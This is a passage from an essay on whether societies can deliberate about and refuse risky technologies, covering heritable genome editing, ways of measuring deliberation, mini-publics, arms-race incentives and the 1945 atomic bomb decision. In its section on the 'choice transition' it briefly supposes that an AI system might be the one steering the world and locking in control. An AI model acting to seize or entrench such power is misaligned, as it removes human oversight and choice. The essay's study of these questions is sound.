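Scale remains a problem because Quakers and peace campers meet face to face and share habits of discussion, which the world's eight billion people do not. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, object that the phrase "broad societal consensus" wrongly suggests that all of society can take part, when poverty and other inequalities exclude much of the world. People with the time and education to take part might think their consensus is broad when those left out would not.

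By 2023 Baylis had conceded that consensus might prove unattainable, though she thought people would be better off for having tried to reach it (Baylis, in *Human Genome Editing*). That is a good reason to seek consensus, but not to require it before going ahead. If consensus is unattainable, requiring it amounts to a permanent ban, and supporters of the requirement would need to defend it as one.

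### Vetoes and borders

Requiring consensus also favours whoever likes things as they are. A religious minority that opposes all embryo research could prevent other people from sparing their children Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder.

The harm from such a veto depends on the alternatives. Most couples at risk can already have their embryos tested and choose one without the mutation, so editing would mainly help the few who cannot produce such an embryo. A veto therefore does little harm now, but it would greatly harm those couples once editing was safe. It is also reasonable to make a step that is hard to reverse harder to approve than to block. That argument is stronger for a gene drive than for the first few edited children. Those children could not undo the change to themselves, but they would barely alter the human population.

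Kaan and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that no agreement can bind a country that rejects it. States can refuse to sign a treaty, and most can withdraw from one they have signed. Researchers can also move to wherever the rules are loosest. In one case of mitochondrial replacement, a New York clinic modified an embryo, and the transfer took place in Mexico to avoid breaking US law. The child was born there in April 2016.

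Kaan and colleagues therefore prefer an "informed adaptive consensus", which people directly involved in the field would form and revise as knowledge grows. Journals, funders, universities and clinics would enforce it by refusing to publish, pay for or offer unethical work. This could move much faster than a treaty. But the threat of not being published would restrain only scientists who want recognition, not a private clinic that needs only customers, so the plan has the same gap as a treaty. Kaan and colleagues also urge scientists to advocate for their work and draw the public's attention to its benefits, which is an awkward role for people who would also help decide whether the work is acceptable.

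Foreign disapproval can sometimes lead a country to change its laws, even where foreign law doesn't apply. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, but only for practising medicine illegally. Townsend (2020), in *Human genome editing*, points out that the experiment broke no civil or criminal law in China, so a licensed doctor might have escaped punishment. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, describe how China amended its Civil Code and Criminal Law after the outcry to prohibit implanting edited human embryos. The pressure succeeded only after the twins had been born.

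### A fair hearing as the standard

Townsend doubts that people will ever reach true consensus on heritable editing and proposes a weaker standard. Officials would consult the public and consider the results properly. They could still decide against the public's view, but they would have to justify it, and public opinion could not override fundamental human rights. *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing* explains that the organisers of a Dutch series of public dialogues on DNA sought neither unanimity nor a simple majority. Researchers who ran a deliberation study in South Africa were also sceptical of universal agreement.

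An outsider can check whether people had a fair hearing. The records would show whether the government announced its plan in time, whether patients and disabled people took part, and whether a minister answered the main objections. Requiring a fair hearing doesn't involve measuring the opinion of a whole society or giving any minority a veto.

The weakness is that a government can hear everyone and then do what it always intended. Suppose a ministry holds forty hearings on licensing embryo editing, 70 percent of the speakers oppose it, and the ministry publishes its reasons and issues the licences anyway. The ministry has arguably met Townsend's standard but has clearly failed Baylis's, because she wants the public to have power over the decision as well as education and engagement.

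Which standard is better depends on how far a mistake would spread. For a treatment that a few families would use, in a country that could stop offering it, a fair hearing and a vote in the legislature seem enough. Britain did roughly this with mitochondrial donation. Parliament passed regulations for it in 2015, and the fertility regulator approved it in December 2016. But no single legislature represents everyone affected by a gene drive that would spread across a continent, so something close to Baylis's threshold is reasonable in that case, at least among the governments of the countries the drive would reach.

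### How people used the years since 2015

Scientific bodies have checked the safety condition repeatedly. After He's announcement, the US academies and the Royal Society convened a commission with members from ten countries. Its *Heritable Human Genome Editing Report Summary* (2020) recommends that nobody attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers can make precise changes reliably and without undesired ones, and finds that they could not yet do so. The commission left the social and ethical questions to others, though its full report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), outlined a debate that each country would need to have, covering the views of patients, religious and moral objections, cost and access. The bioethicist Jackie Leach Scully, in *Heritable human genome editing* (2020), thought that leaving these questions to others was a step in the right direction, because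 they deserve more than a couple of chapters at the end of a scientific report.

The organisers of the third summit, in London in March 2023, said heritable editing was "unacceptable at this time". They added that public discussion was important for deciding whether anyone should use it. Baylis welcomed this as a return to the question the 2018 organisers had passed over.

No comparable check of the consensus condition appears in the public record. The 2015 organisers inferred from existing bans that society had not agreed. In May 2025 three organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies also reported a lack of consensus, in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They had held a conference with scientists, patients, religious leaders, ethicists and executives, a wider group than Asilomar's but still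 an invited one. CNN's Katie Hunt reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026) that it remains unclear how far the public supports the idea.

The three organisations asked for a ten-year global moratorium because heritable editing was unsafe, met few needs that other therapies could not, and had no ethical consensus behind it. They also wanted stricter laws, no academic or financial reward for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to equipment. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that their call has no legal force. Many of their members develop treatments that edit patients' non-reproductive cells, and they worry that a scandal over edited babies would damage the whole field. Like many experts, they therefore have an interest in the outcome.

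Companies have meanwhile begun to prepare for embryo editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering it in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. For NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026, updated 1 October), she showed reporters a laboratory where her staff test gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. The work is at an early stage, and US law forbids using edited embryos to make babies. Such companies led the three organisations to repeat their call in November 2025. Smith and Hunt repeated it in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, arguing that inclusive public dialogue had still not dealt adequately with eugenics and inequality.

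Researchers have made progress on safety. Hunt describes two 2026 studies that used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA, on human embryos with unprecedented precision. Six years earlier, Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in the studies, thought editing embryos was a "non-starter". She now thinks therapeutic use may be possible one day, though scientists warn of significant obstacles.

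Lawmakers and scholars used the time too. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries that found 70 with clear policies against heritable editing and none that allowed it. China's largest database of academic articles had fewer than ten on the ethics and regulation of human genome editing for 2015 and 205 for 2019. Efforts to involve the public were much smaller. Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, a network that holds its own summits, was still asking for a worldwide process to write a charter on technology and human dignity.

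People have had ample time to discuss heritable editing in the nearly eleven years since the first summit, and there is still time to decide because the technique is not yet safe. Nobody knows when it will be. If researchers solved the remaining problems by the end of 2028, then to finish the two years of discussion proposed in 2019 by that date, a country would have to begin before the end of 2026.

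## How the quality of public deliberation is measured

A government that wants public agreement, or even a fair hearing, has to find out what people think once they have considered a question. Opinion polls can't measure this. *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing* (Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues, 2022) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 71 percent of Americans favoured heritable editing to prevent incurable and potentially fatal diseases. That figure gives the same weight to someone who first heard of genome editing from the interviewer as to a patient who has thought about it for years.

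Repeated polls can show that opinion has changed, but not whether an argument, an advertisement or a scandal changed it. To measure deliberation, researchers therefore have to study what people say to one another or compare people's reasons with their choices. Polls are still better for learning what millions of people think today.

### What makes a discussion fair

Much of this research starts from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, and that people discover such rules by giving and criticising reasons. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, sum up his conditions in six points:

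- Everyone competent may take part, raise any point and question the rules of the discussion, free from coercion.
- Speakers give reasons for what they claim.
- They consider the good of the whole community as well as their own.
- They respect other people and take opposing arguments seriously.
- They try to reach an agreement that all can accept, even if they fail.
- They mean what they say.

The American political scientist James Fishkin set out conditions for an organised forum in *When the People Speak* (2009). Participants need accurate information and a balanced discussion, in which each side answers the other's arguments. The main positions held by the public should be represented. Participants should weigh the arguments sincerely and judge each on its merits, whoever makes it. A meeting on gene drives at which a malaria doctor speaks for an hour and an ecologist for five minutes fails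 the balance condition, even if both tell the truth.

Fishkin had in mind a mini-public, a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and report a judgement. The Cambridge board that reviewed recombinant DNA research was similar, but the city manager picked its members. In Fishkin's version, the deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, bring them together with opposing experts, and survey them again.

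### Scoring speeches

Steenbergen and colleagues turned Habermas's conditions into the Discourse Quality Index. Coders divide a debate into speeches, counting each interruption as a separate speech. They score only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done.

The index has seven categories, and the scale for justification shows best how it works. Suppose a councillor wants to ban gene-drive mosquitoes.

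- If she only calls for a ban, she scores 0.
- If she calls for a ban and mentions the bats, she scores 1, because she has given a reason without connecting it to the ban.
- If she explains that bats eat mosquitoes and would starve without them, she scores 2.
- If she adds a second complete argument, she scores 3.

Another category records whether the speaker could take part normally (1) or complained of an interruption (0). Coders also note whether the speaker appealed to the interests of a particular group (0), to nobody's interests in particular (1) or to the common good (2). One speech can receive both a 0 and a 2 for its appeals.

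Three categories measure respect for the groups a policy would help, for other people's demands and for counterarguments. A speaker scores 0 for saying only negative things about a group, 1 for making no explicit judgement and 2 for saying at least something positive. The last category measures willingness to seek a compromise. Steenbergen and colleagues left out sincerity because coders can't observe what a speaker really wants.

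Bächtiger and Lindell, in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, used the index to compare politicians in the Swiss, German, American and British parliaments with citizens who took part in Europolis, a deliberative poll on migration held in Brussels in 2009. About 39 percent of the parliamentary speeches contained at least two complete justifications, compared with 10 percent of the citizens' speeches. But 24 percent of the parliamentary speeches were disrespectful, compared with 4 percent of the citizens'.

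The index has no passing score, so Bächtiger and Lindell offer benchmarks such as a Swiss parliamentary committee's private meetings on language policy. In the committee's four best sessions, the share of well-justified speeches reached 68 percent. Scores can show that one debate was better than another, but not that either was good enough for an irreversible decision.

The index also favours people who argue like politicians. Steiner (2012), in *Appendix*, notes that researchers designed it for parliaments and had to modify it for ordinary citizens. It gives no credit to a participant who listens closely and changes her mind without speaking, so *Measuring Democratic Listening* proposes a separate index.

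Trained coders can take several weeks to score a single debate. In *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, Bosley (2024) had language models score about 1,000 speeches from the US Congress and reports that they performed about as well as expert coders. However, he describes the category for the content of a justification in terms of facts and balance, whereas the original definition is based on whose interests a speaker appeals to. Anyone using such a system would need to check that it applies the original definitions.

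### Comparing reasons with preferences

A debate can be polite and well argued even when everyone ignores an awkward fact. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures how discussion affects people's thinking. Its Deliberative Reason Index is based on the idea that people who have understood an issue together should disagree about what to do roughly as much as they disagree about the reasons.

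Participants first sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, from "most agree" to "most disagree". The considerations include both facts and values. Participants then rank a handful of policies. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between how the two sorted the considerations and another between how they ranked the policies. Each correlation runs from 1 for identical views to −1 for opposite ones. The researchers plot the two correlations against each other and measure the pair's distance from the diagonal line where the correlations are equal, which is the difference between them divided by √2. The index combines the distances for all pairs, and smaller distances give a higher score.

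In an invented example, three islanders rank three policies on gene-drive mosquitoes. Ann prefers a full release, then a small trial, then a ban. Ben's order is the reverse. Cara wants the trial first, then the release, then the ban. Nobody changes their ranking during the discussion.

| Pair | Considerations before | Considerations after | Preferences throughout | Distance before | Distance after |
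|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 0.8 | −0.7 | −1.0 | 1.27 | 0.21 |
| Ann and Cara | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Average | | | | 0.66 | 0.14 |

At first Ann and Ben agree on nearly all the considerations but want opposite things, so something else, such as a slogan or party loyalty, may be driving their choices. Discussion reveals that Ben thinks people have no right to wipe out a species, while Ann puts human lives first. Their considerations now differ about as much as their preferences do. The islanders are no closer to agreement, but their score has risen because their reasons explain their disagreement.

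Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums, and the score rose in 16. Most scores fall between 0 and 1, and taking part raised the score by about 0.11 on average. The largest gain came from a 12-person citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia, whose score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Campaigners on both sides had made misleading claims about the road, and the jurors agreed on far more than their first preferences suggested.

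Scores might also rise because people fill in the same survey twice. Two studies checked this with control groups who completed the surveys without deliberating. In Uppsala, Sweden, the control group's score fell from 0.40 to 0.28, while the scores of two deliberating groups rose from 0.34 to 0.53 and from 0.43 to 0.67. The evidence from an Australian citizens' jury on genome editing is weaker. The jury's score rose from 0.34 to 0.47 and its control group's only from 0.43 to 0.45, but the two final scores were almost equal, so the jury's gain may mainly reflect its lower starting score.

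The design of a forum affected the results more than the participants' age, sex or education did. Groups did best when they first worked out their own rules for the discussion, and this helped most on complex issues. In Western Australia, the score for a jury of ordinary citizens discussing biobanks, which store human tissue for research, rose from 0.21 to 0.50, while the score for a parallel group of stakeholders fell from 0.33 to 0.27.

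Niemeyer and colleagues have a good reply to the concern that people simply conform. They point out that people who adopted the majority's preference without its reasons would lower the score, and that participants answer the surveys in private. But the index can't detect a shared mistake. If every expert wrongly told the islanders that gene drives fade away after one generation, the islanders could still form perfectly consistent views. The analysis also covers only 387 of the 722 participants, and all the forums took place in Western countries.

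### South Africa's evenings on genome editing

Thaldar and colleagues held what they describe as the first public engagement study on heritable genome editing in Africa. They advertised on Facebook, and 2,474 people registered, of whom 1,205 were eligible. Among other things, participants had to have internet access and be willing to discuss their opinions. Candidates then studied briefing material and had to answer every question in an exam correctly. They could retake it as often as they liked, and some took it more than 100 times, so the researchers kept only the 70 people who had passed within ten attempts. They chose 30 of these, partly by lot, to include people of different races, ages, religions and levels of education, but one withdrew before the study began.

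The remaining 29 met on Zoom on three consecutive evenings, for about eight hours altogether. Each evening they talked in groups of five for 25 minutes, reported to the full meeting, and then talked in new groups for another 35. Trained facilitators encouraged them to look for consensus but did not require it. They considered 13 proposals for what the law should let parents do, assuming each time that editing was safe and effective. They voted a week before the meetings, at the end of each evening, and a week afterwards.

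Support for letting parents prevent a serious inherited disease without further conditions rose from 65 to 93 percent. For Down's syndrome it rose from 45 to 79 percent, and for making a child immune to tuberculosis from 38 to 59 percent. Large majorities opposed editing for intelligence, personality or looks before and after deliberation. The transcripts contain reasons that a poll would have missed. Participants repeatedly mentioned the burden of tuberculosis and HIV on South Africa's health system, which helps explain why they accepted uses that people elsewhere have called immoral.

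Only those three changes out of 13 were statistically significant. At the usual 5 percent level, 13 tests would produce less than one significant result by chance on average, so the three are probably not all flukes. But the study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of three weeks of thinking about the subject.

### GM Nation? and a forum on chatbots

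In 2003, the British government paid for a much larger exercise, a national debate on genetically modified crops called "GM Nation?". Over six weeks that summer, people held more than 600 meetings, most of them organised locally, and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. According to the official report, *GM Nation? The Findings of the Public Debate* (2003), 54 percent of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom, and 86 percent were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food.

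Anyone could attend the debate, so people with strong views were more likely to come. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, who evaluated the debate, surveyed 1,363 people across Britain that year and found that 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and many were undecided. The survey and the debate's questionnaires asked different questions, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them is too wide to treat the questionnaires as representative of public opinion.

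The organisers had foreseen this problem, so they also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. The recruits met in ten small groups, spent two weeks looking into GM crops, and met again. They became more worried about the risks, but also more willing to accept some benefits, for instance to medicine or poorer countries. These groups are better evidence than the open meetings of what Britons might have concluded after some thought, but 77 people is a small number to base national policy on.

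Companies have begun to hold such exercises on AI. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, convened 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States online to discuss AI chatbots in groups. Most concluded that, as long as users knew, it was acceptable for chatbots to use past conversations to improve their answers and to seem human. In 2025, the lab announced a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Involving competitors makes it harder for any one company to steer the questions, but they all want to sell AI agents.

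### AI as a mediator

A facilitator can help only a few people at a time, so researchers have tested whether AI could do part of the job. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements for the whole group and predicted which one the members would like best. The members criticised that draft, and the system revised it.

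More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. However, the human mediators were not professionals, and the participants never spoke to each other. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that was well written but wrong.

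A larger trial in 2025 used AI for a simpler task. About 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted some 4,000 ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's, and software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the results. Far more people took part than in any mini-public, but they couldn't reply to one another, so the exercise was closer to a poll in which participants write the questions. Giving participants the Deliberative Reason Index survey before and after would show whether such systems help people understand an issue or only help them find wording they can all accept.

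### From a small group to a society

A mini-public's support for a technology, even after excellent deliberation, does not mean that society supports it or would support it after equal thought.

One reason is how the participants were selected. The 29 South Africans had volunteered, passed an exam and agreed to three evenings of debate, and none was over 59. In *A virtual deliberative public engagement study on heritable genome editing*, Thaldar, Townsend and colleagues (2021) had explained in advance that they wanted a diverse group rather than a representative one, because it would raise more arguments. That aim is reasonable, but the later paper concludes that "well informed, considered public opinion in South Africa" supports editing for serious conditions, even though it disclaims any attempt to project its results onto a population. Even if the 29 had been a random sample, a result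 of 59 percent would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

Organisers also influence the result through the questions they choose. The researchers in the South African study assumed that editing was safe, which removed the objection that matters most to many people. Some of them had already published principles, the first of which was that South Africa should regulate heritable editing and not ban it. The team built safety into every proposal after a pilot study because it was such a common condition for accepting editing. The votes therefore show what these people would accept if editing were safe, which is useful but does little to settle whether to allow it now.

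Discussion can also push people to extremes, which Sunstein calls group polarisation. In his example, people who oppose gun control oppose it more strongly after talking to each other. In South Africa, support for editing to prevent serious disease was already high and rose further, which could be polarisation or the effect of good arguments. Most participants also favoured editing for immunity to Covid-19, but opposition to it rose from 24 to 41 percent. That is a move against the group's initial leaning, though it may be due to chance. Fishkin replies that Sunstein's experiments lacked balanced briefings, moderators and confidential questionnaires. He reports that groups in deliberative polls move away from the middle only about half the time. This is good evidence that organisers can prevent polarisation, but it doesn't show that all of them do.

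Only the members of a mini-public take part in its deliberation. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that asking other citizens to accept its conclusions means asking them to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot hold to account. Defenders answer that a mini-public can instead help everyone else think. In Oregon, a panel of citizens studies a ballot measure before a referendum, and Niemeyer and colleagues cite evidence that voters learned from one such panel. A mini-public is most useful in that role. It can show which arguments persuade people who have time to examine them, but it can't give consent on behalf of people who never heard those arguments. A government may also ignore its advice, however good the discussion was.

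### How much time people need

These exercises took little time. In South Africa, participants discussed five of the 13 proposals on the first evening, with about 12 minutes of small-group discussion for each. Of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, 17 lasted three to four days, and the other two were shorter. Longer forums did not score higher, as the estimated effect of an extra day was −0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the forums varied so little in length that we can't tell from this comparison whether three weeks would be better than three days.

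Preparing a mini-public takes much longer than the discussion itself. Organisers have to write balanced material, recruit participants, train facilitators and run a pilot. Thaldar and colleagues published their plan in August 2021 and their results in November 2022, though academic publishing took up part of that time. A government with a year to decide could therefore hold a good mini-public.

A year is far too short for a whole society to deliberate in this way. South Africa has roughly 40 million adults, and giving each of them the same three evenings in groups of 30 would require more than 1.3 million groups, with seven facilitators each. Most people would instead have to get the arguments from news reports, schools, churches and conversations with friends, and none of these exercises measured how long that takes.

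## Whether the outcome of deliberation can change the decision

A society has a real opportunity to deliberate about a technology only if it can still reject or delay it. A government can recruit a mini-public fairly and give it balanced evidence, but if it will go ahead with what it has already ordered whatever the participants conclude, their deliberation can't affect the decision.

Deliberation can be capable of changing a decision even when refusal is unlikely. If the case for a new vaccine is overwhelming, a parliament may approve it unanimously after an honest debate. That debate could have changed the decision if the vaccine would have been refused had members concluded against it. Contracts, budgets and dates are often better evidence of this than speeches. For example, if a minister signed a building contract in March, hearings in June were probably not going to determine whether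 to build.

Refusal, like a change of course within the decision window, counts as possible even if it has drawbacks, as long as the decision-makers could have withstood them.

Deliberation sometimes fails to change a decision because the people in charge do not listen. A binding referendum, or a parliamentary vote that the government might lose, can force them to. Sometimes the people affected do not know what is happening, like the islanders whose council tested modified fish in secret, and they need the facts before the release. Sometimes a rival will go ahead anyway. Even if citizens are well informed and their government is willing to obey them, their refusal would stop only their own country's programme. This obstacle is the hardest to remove because it lies outside the society that is deliberating.

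### Why two countries that want to wait may not

Suppose two countries, North and South, are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. The numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for North and then for South.

| | South waits | South builds |
|---|---|---|
| North waits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| North builds | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

North and South each do best when both wait, which gives each a payoff of 4. If North waits and South builds, North is at South's mercy and gets 0. If North builds, it gets 3 when South waits and 2 when South builds. Suppose North thinks South will wait with probability p. Waiting is then worth 4p to North, and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so waiting is better only if p is above two-thirds. If each country is 60 percent sure that the other will wait, both build, and each gets 2 instead of 4.

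Better deliberation within North would not change this. Its citizens could all agree that the world would be better without the weapon and still decide to build it.

If North could detect a South Korean-style secret programme early enough to respond, being left behind would do less harm.

South Korea secretly worked towards nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, until the United States found out and pressed it to stop. If early detection raised the value of being left behind from 0 to 1.5, North would need to be only one-third sure that South would wait.

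The problem is worse if each country most wants to be the only one with the weapon. If building alone is worth 5, North does better by building whatever South does, so trusting South not to build is no longer enough to keep North from building.

### The choice transition

Competition is one reason nobody may be in control of the largest changes. In *The Choice Transition* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas argue that forces without foresight have shaped most of history. Physics led to life, evolution led to humans, and culture spread farming and religion. Humans can look ahead, but so far they steer well only on small and medium scales, as when they plan a building or a vaccination campaign. People in the 1870s probably did not hope for their great-great-grandchildren to live with nuclear weapons and climate change.

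The essay argues that old laws, market pressures and arms races determine much of what happens, because people understand long-run effects poorly, often care more about the near future, and struggle to work together. Factory farming, for example, grew out of many separate decisions to buy meat, although many people find the result repugnant.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use the term "choice transition" for a shift in which deliberate steering becomes strong enough to control which new forces arise. Whoever was steering could then block anything that threatened their control, so the shift might never be reversed. It would require sufficiently powerful people or other agents who could foresee new forces, cared about the long term and could coordinate. The world falls far short on all three today, but Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think such a transition is very likely at some point. AI could bring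 it sooner by improving foresight and coordination, or by concentrating power.

If they are right, humanity cannot yet reliably refuse a technology at the largest scale, though it has some power to do so at smaller scales, as the pause in recombinant DNA research showed. The transition would not necessarily give everyone that power, because a democratic world republic, a dictator or an AI system could do the steering.

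One reader of the essay objected that the earlier forces, apart from the physical ones, were all forms of competition. Lasting control would require controlling every kind of competition forever, even within the steering group's own decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that the shift would be permanent, but a society that could steer for only two centuries could still refuse many technologies.

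### Whether competition will settle the future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi examines the possibility that humanity never gains this control. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, although early farmers were worse fed and more often ill. A band that discussed farming carefully and rejected it could still have lost its land to neighbours who farmed.

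Assadi lists three conditions, any of which could make choice possible:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but have unwanted long-run effects.
- Strong coordination could achieve the same without a single ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving one spot along each day. They monitored one another without any outside authority.
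- A strong advantage for defenders would let a group ignore its competitors. The sea once protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands from farmers in this way.

If choice requires at least one of these three conditions, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as all three being absent. Someone who gives each condition a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones fail, must put the chance of such a future at one in eight or more. To bring that minimum below 1 percent, they would have to give each condition about a 79 percent chance, again assuming the earlier ones fail. The chance could be higher than the minimum, because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition.

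Modern states often make choices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He suspects that the freedom to make such choices is temporary, because people today are rich enough to bear the losses and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate these choices. If growth and invention eventually stop, competition may start to eliminate them. That is speculative, and it matters little for decisions in the next few decades, when countries will probably still have some of this freedom.

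Strong coordination is the condition closest to what states already do. They limited chlorofluorocarbons this way, and a slowdown of AI that the United States and China could both verify would be another example. The main difficulty is making promises credible. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing a climate treaty should deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke it. In the weapons example, a deposit worth more than 2 would make waiting the better choice for North even if building alone were worth 5. But someone would have to hold the deposit and find out who had cheated.

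Cheating can be hard to spot. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote inspection software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The winning program looked legitimate, but it could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

### The danger of a power that can stop everyone

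A power strong enough to end competition could also prevent everyone else from choosing, so a government created to prevent irreversible mistakes could itself cause lock-in. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than past dictatorships. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. Its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival, and stay in power by forbidding all change.

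Assadi therefore suggests that coordination among many countries may be more promising than world government. A treaty that covers one technology, has an end date and lets several governments appoint inspectors gives nobody general power. Countries would have to negotiate again for each new technology, but that is probably worth it, because they can abandon a bad treaty far more easily than they could remove a world dictator.

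### The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

Early in 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues abroad not to publish results that might help someone build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. That summer Szilard helped write a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a bomb. In 1941 Roosevelt limited policy discussions to a handful of advisers.

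The atomic bomb programme began as a race with Germany, but the work continued even as Germany neared defeat and the fear of a German bomb faded. CERN Courier finds it remarkable that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to go on, since Japan did not have the resources to build a bomb.

In May 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic energy. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) lists eight members, nearly all civilians, including James Byrnes as President Truman's representative. Four senior scientists, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, advised the committee as the Science Panel. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

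The members knew about the bomb and could question its makers, and it was still possible to warn Japan or choose another target. According to the US government history *The Manhattan Project*, they discussed a demonstration over lunch and rejected it because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value. These were serious reasons, but the members had little time to test them over one lunch.

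Evidence also suggests that the main question had already been decided. Compton later said it had seemed "a foregone conclusion that the bomb would be used". General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, said the committee existed less to give advice than to show that the War Department had not decided alone. A separate group had already recommended target cities on 10 May. But Stimson removed Kyoto from the list because of its cultural importance, so someone with enough authority could still refuse a particular target.

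Compton briefed scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory on 2 June, and seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, replied with *The Franck Report*, dated 11 June (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The seven described themselves as a small group aware of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other nations might overcome the American lead in three or four years. They thought only "lack of mutual trust" stood in the way of an agreement to prevent nuclear war. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust, so they proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

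They also argued that if no agreement could be reached, the United States should keep the bomb secret for as long as possible, because using it would start an arms race while the American stockpile was still small. Their case for waiting therefore did not depend entirely on trusting the Soviet Union.

The Science Panel (1945) reported on 16 June that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, explains that the panel had changed the demonstration's intended audience from the allied nations to the Japanese government. The panel addressed whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, but Franck's group had mainly asked how to prevent an arms race. The Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice on 21 June. The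 panel had also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, but in July Truman only hinted at it to the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin.

In July, Compton had Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, ask its scientists what they thought. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he had tried to reach:

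| Proposal | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most likely to end the war quickly with few American losses | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in America to Japanese representatives, then offer a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
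| Keep it secret and do not use it | 3 | 2% |

About 85 percent of the voters wanted something other than immediate full use. But 61 percent chose either full use or a "military demonstration in Japan", which could have meant bombing a small base or a city. Both supporters and opponents of the attack could therefore cite the result as support. The voters knew far more than the public did, but they chose privately from a list, and the poll included no discussion.

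In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers asked Truman on 17 July to consider the moral responsibilities involved and not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), military authorities stopped people at Oak Ridge from circulating the petition, and at Los Alamos Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. Many workers could not have signed anyway, because they did not know they were building a bomb. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves through Groves's deputy. Groves kept it until August, and Stimson's assistant then filed it. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

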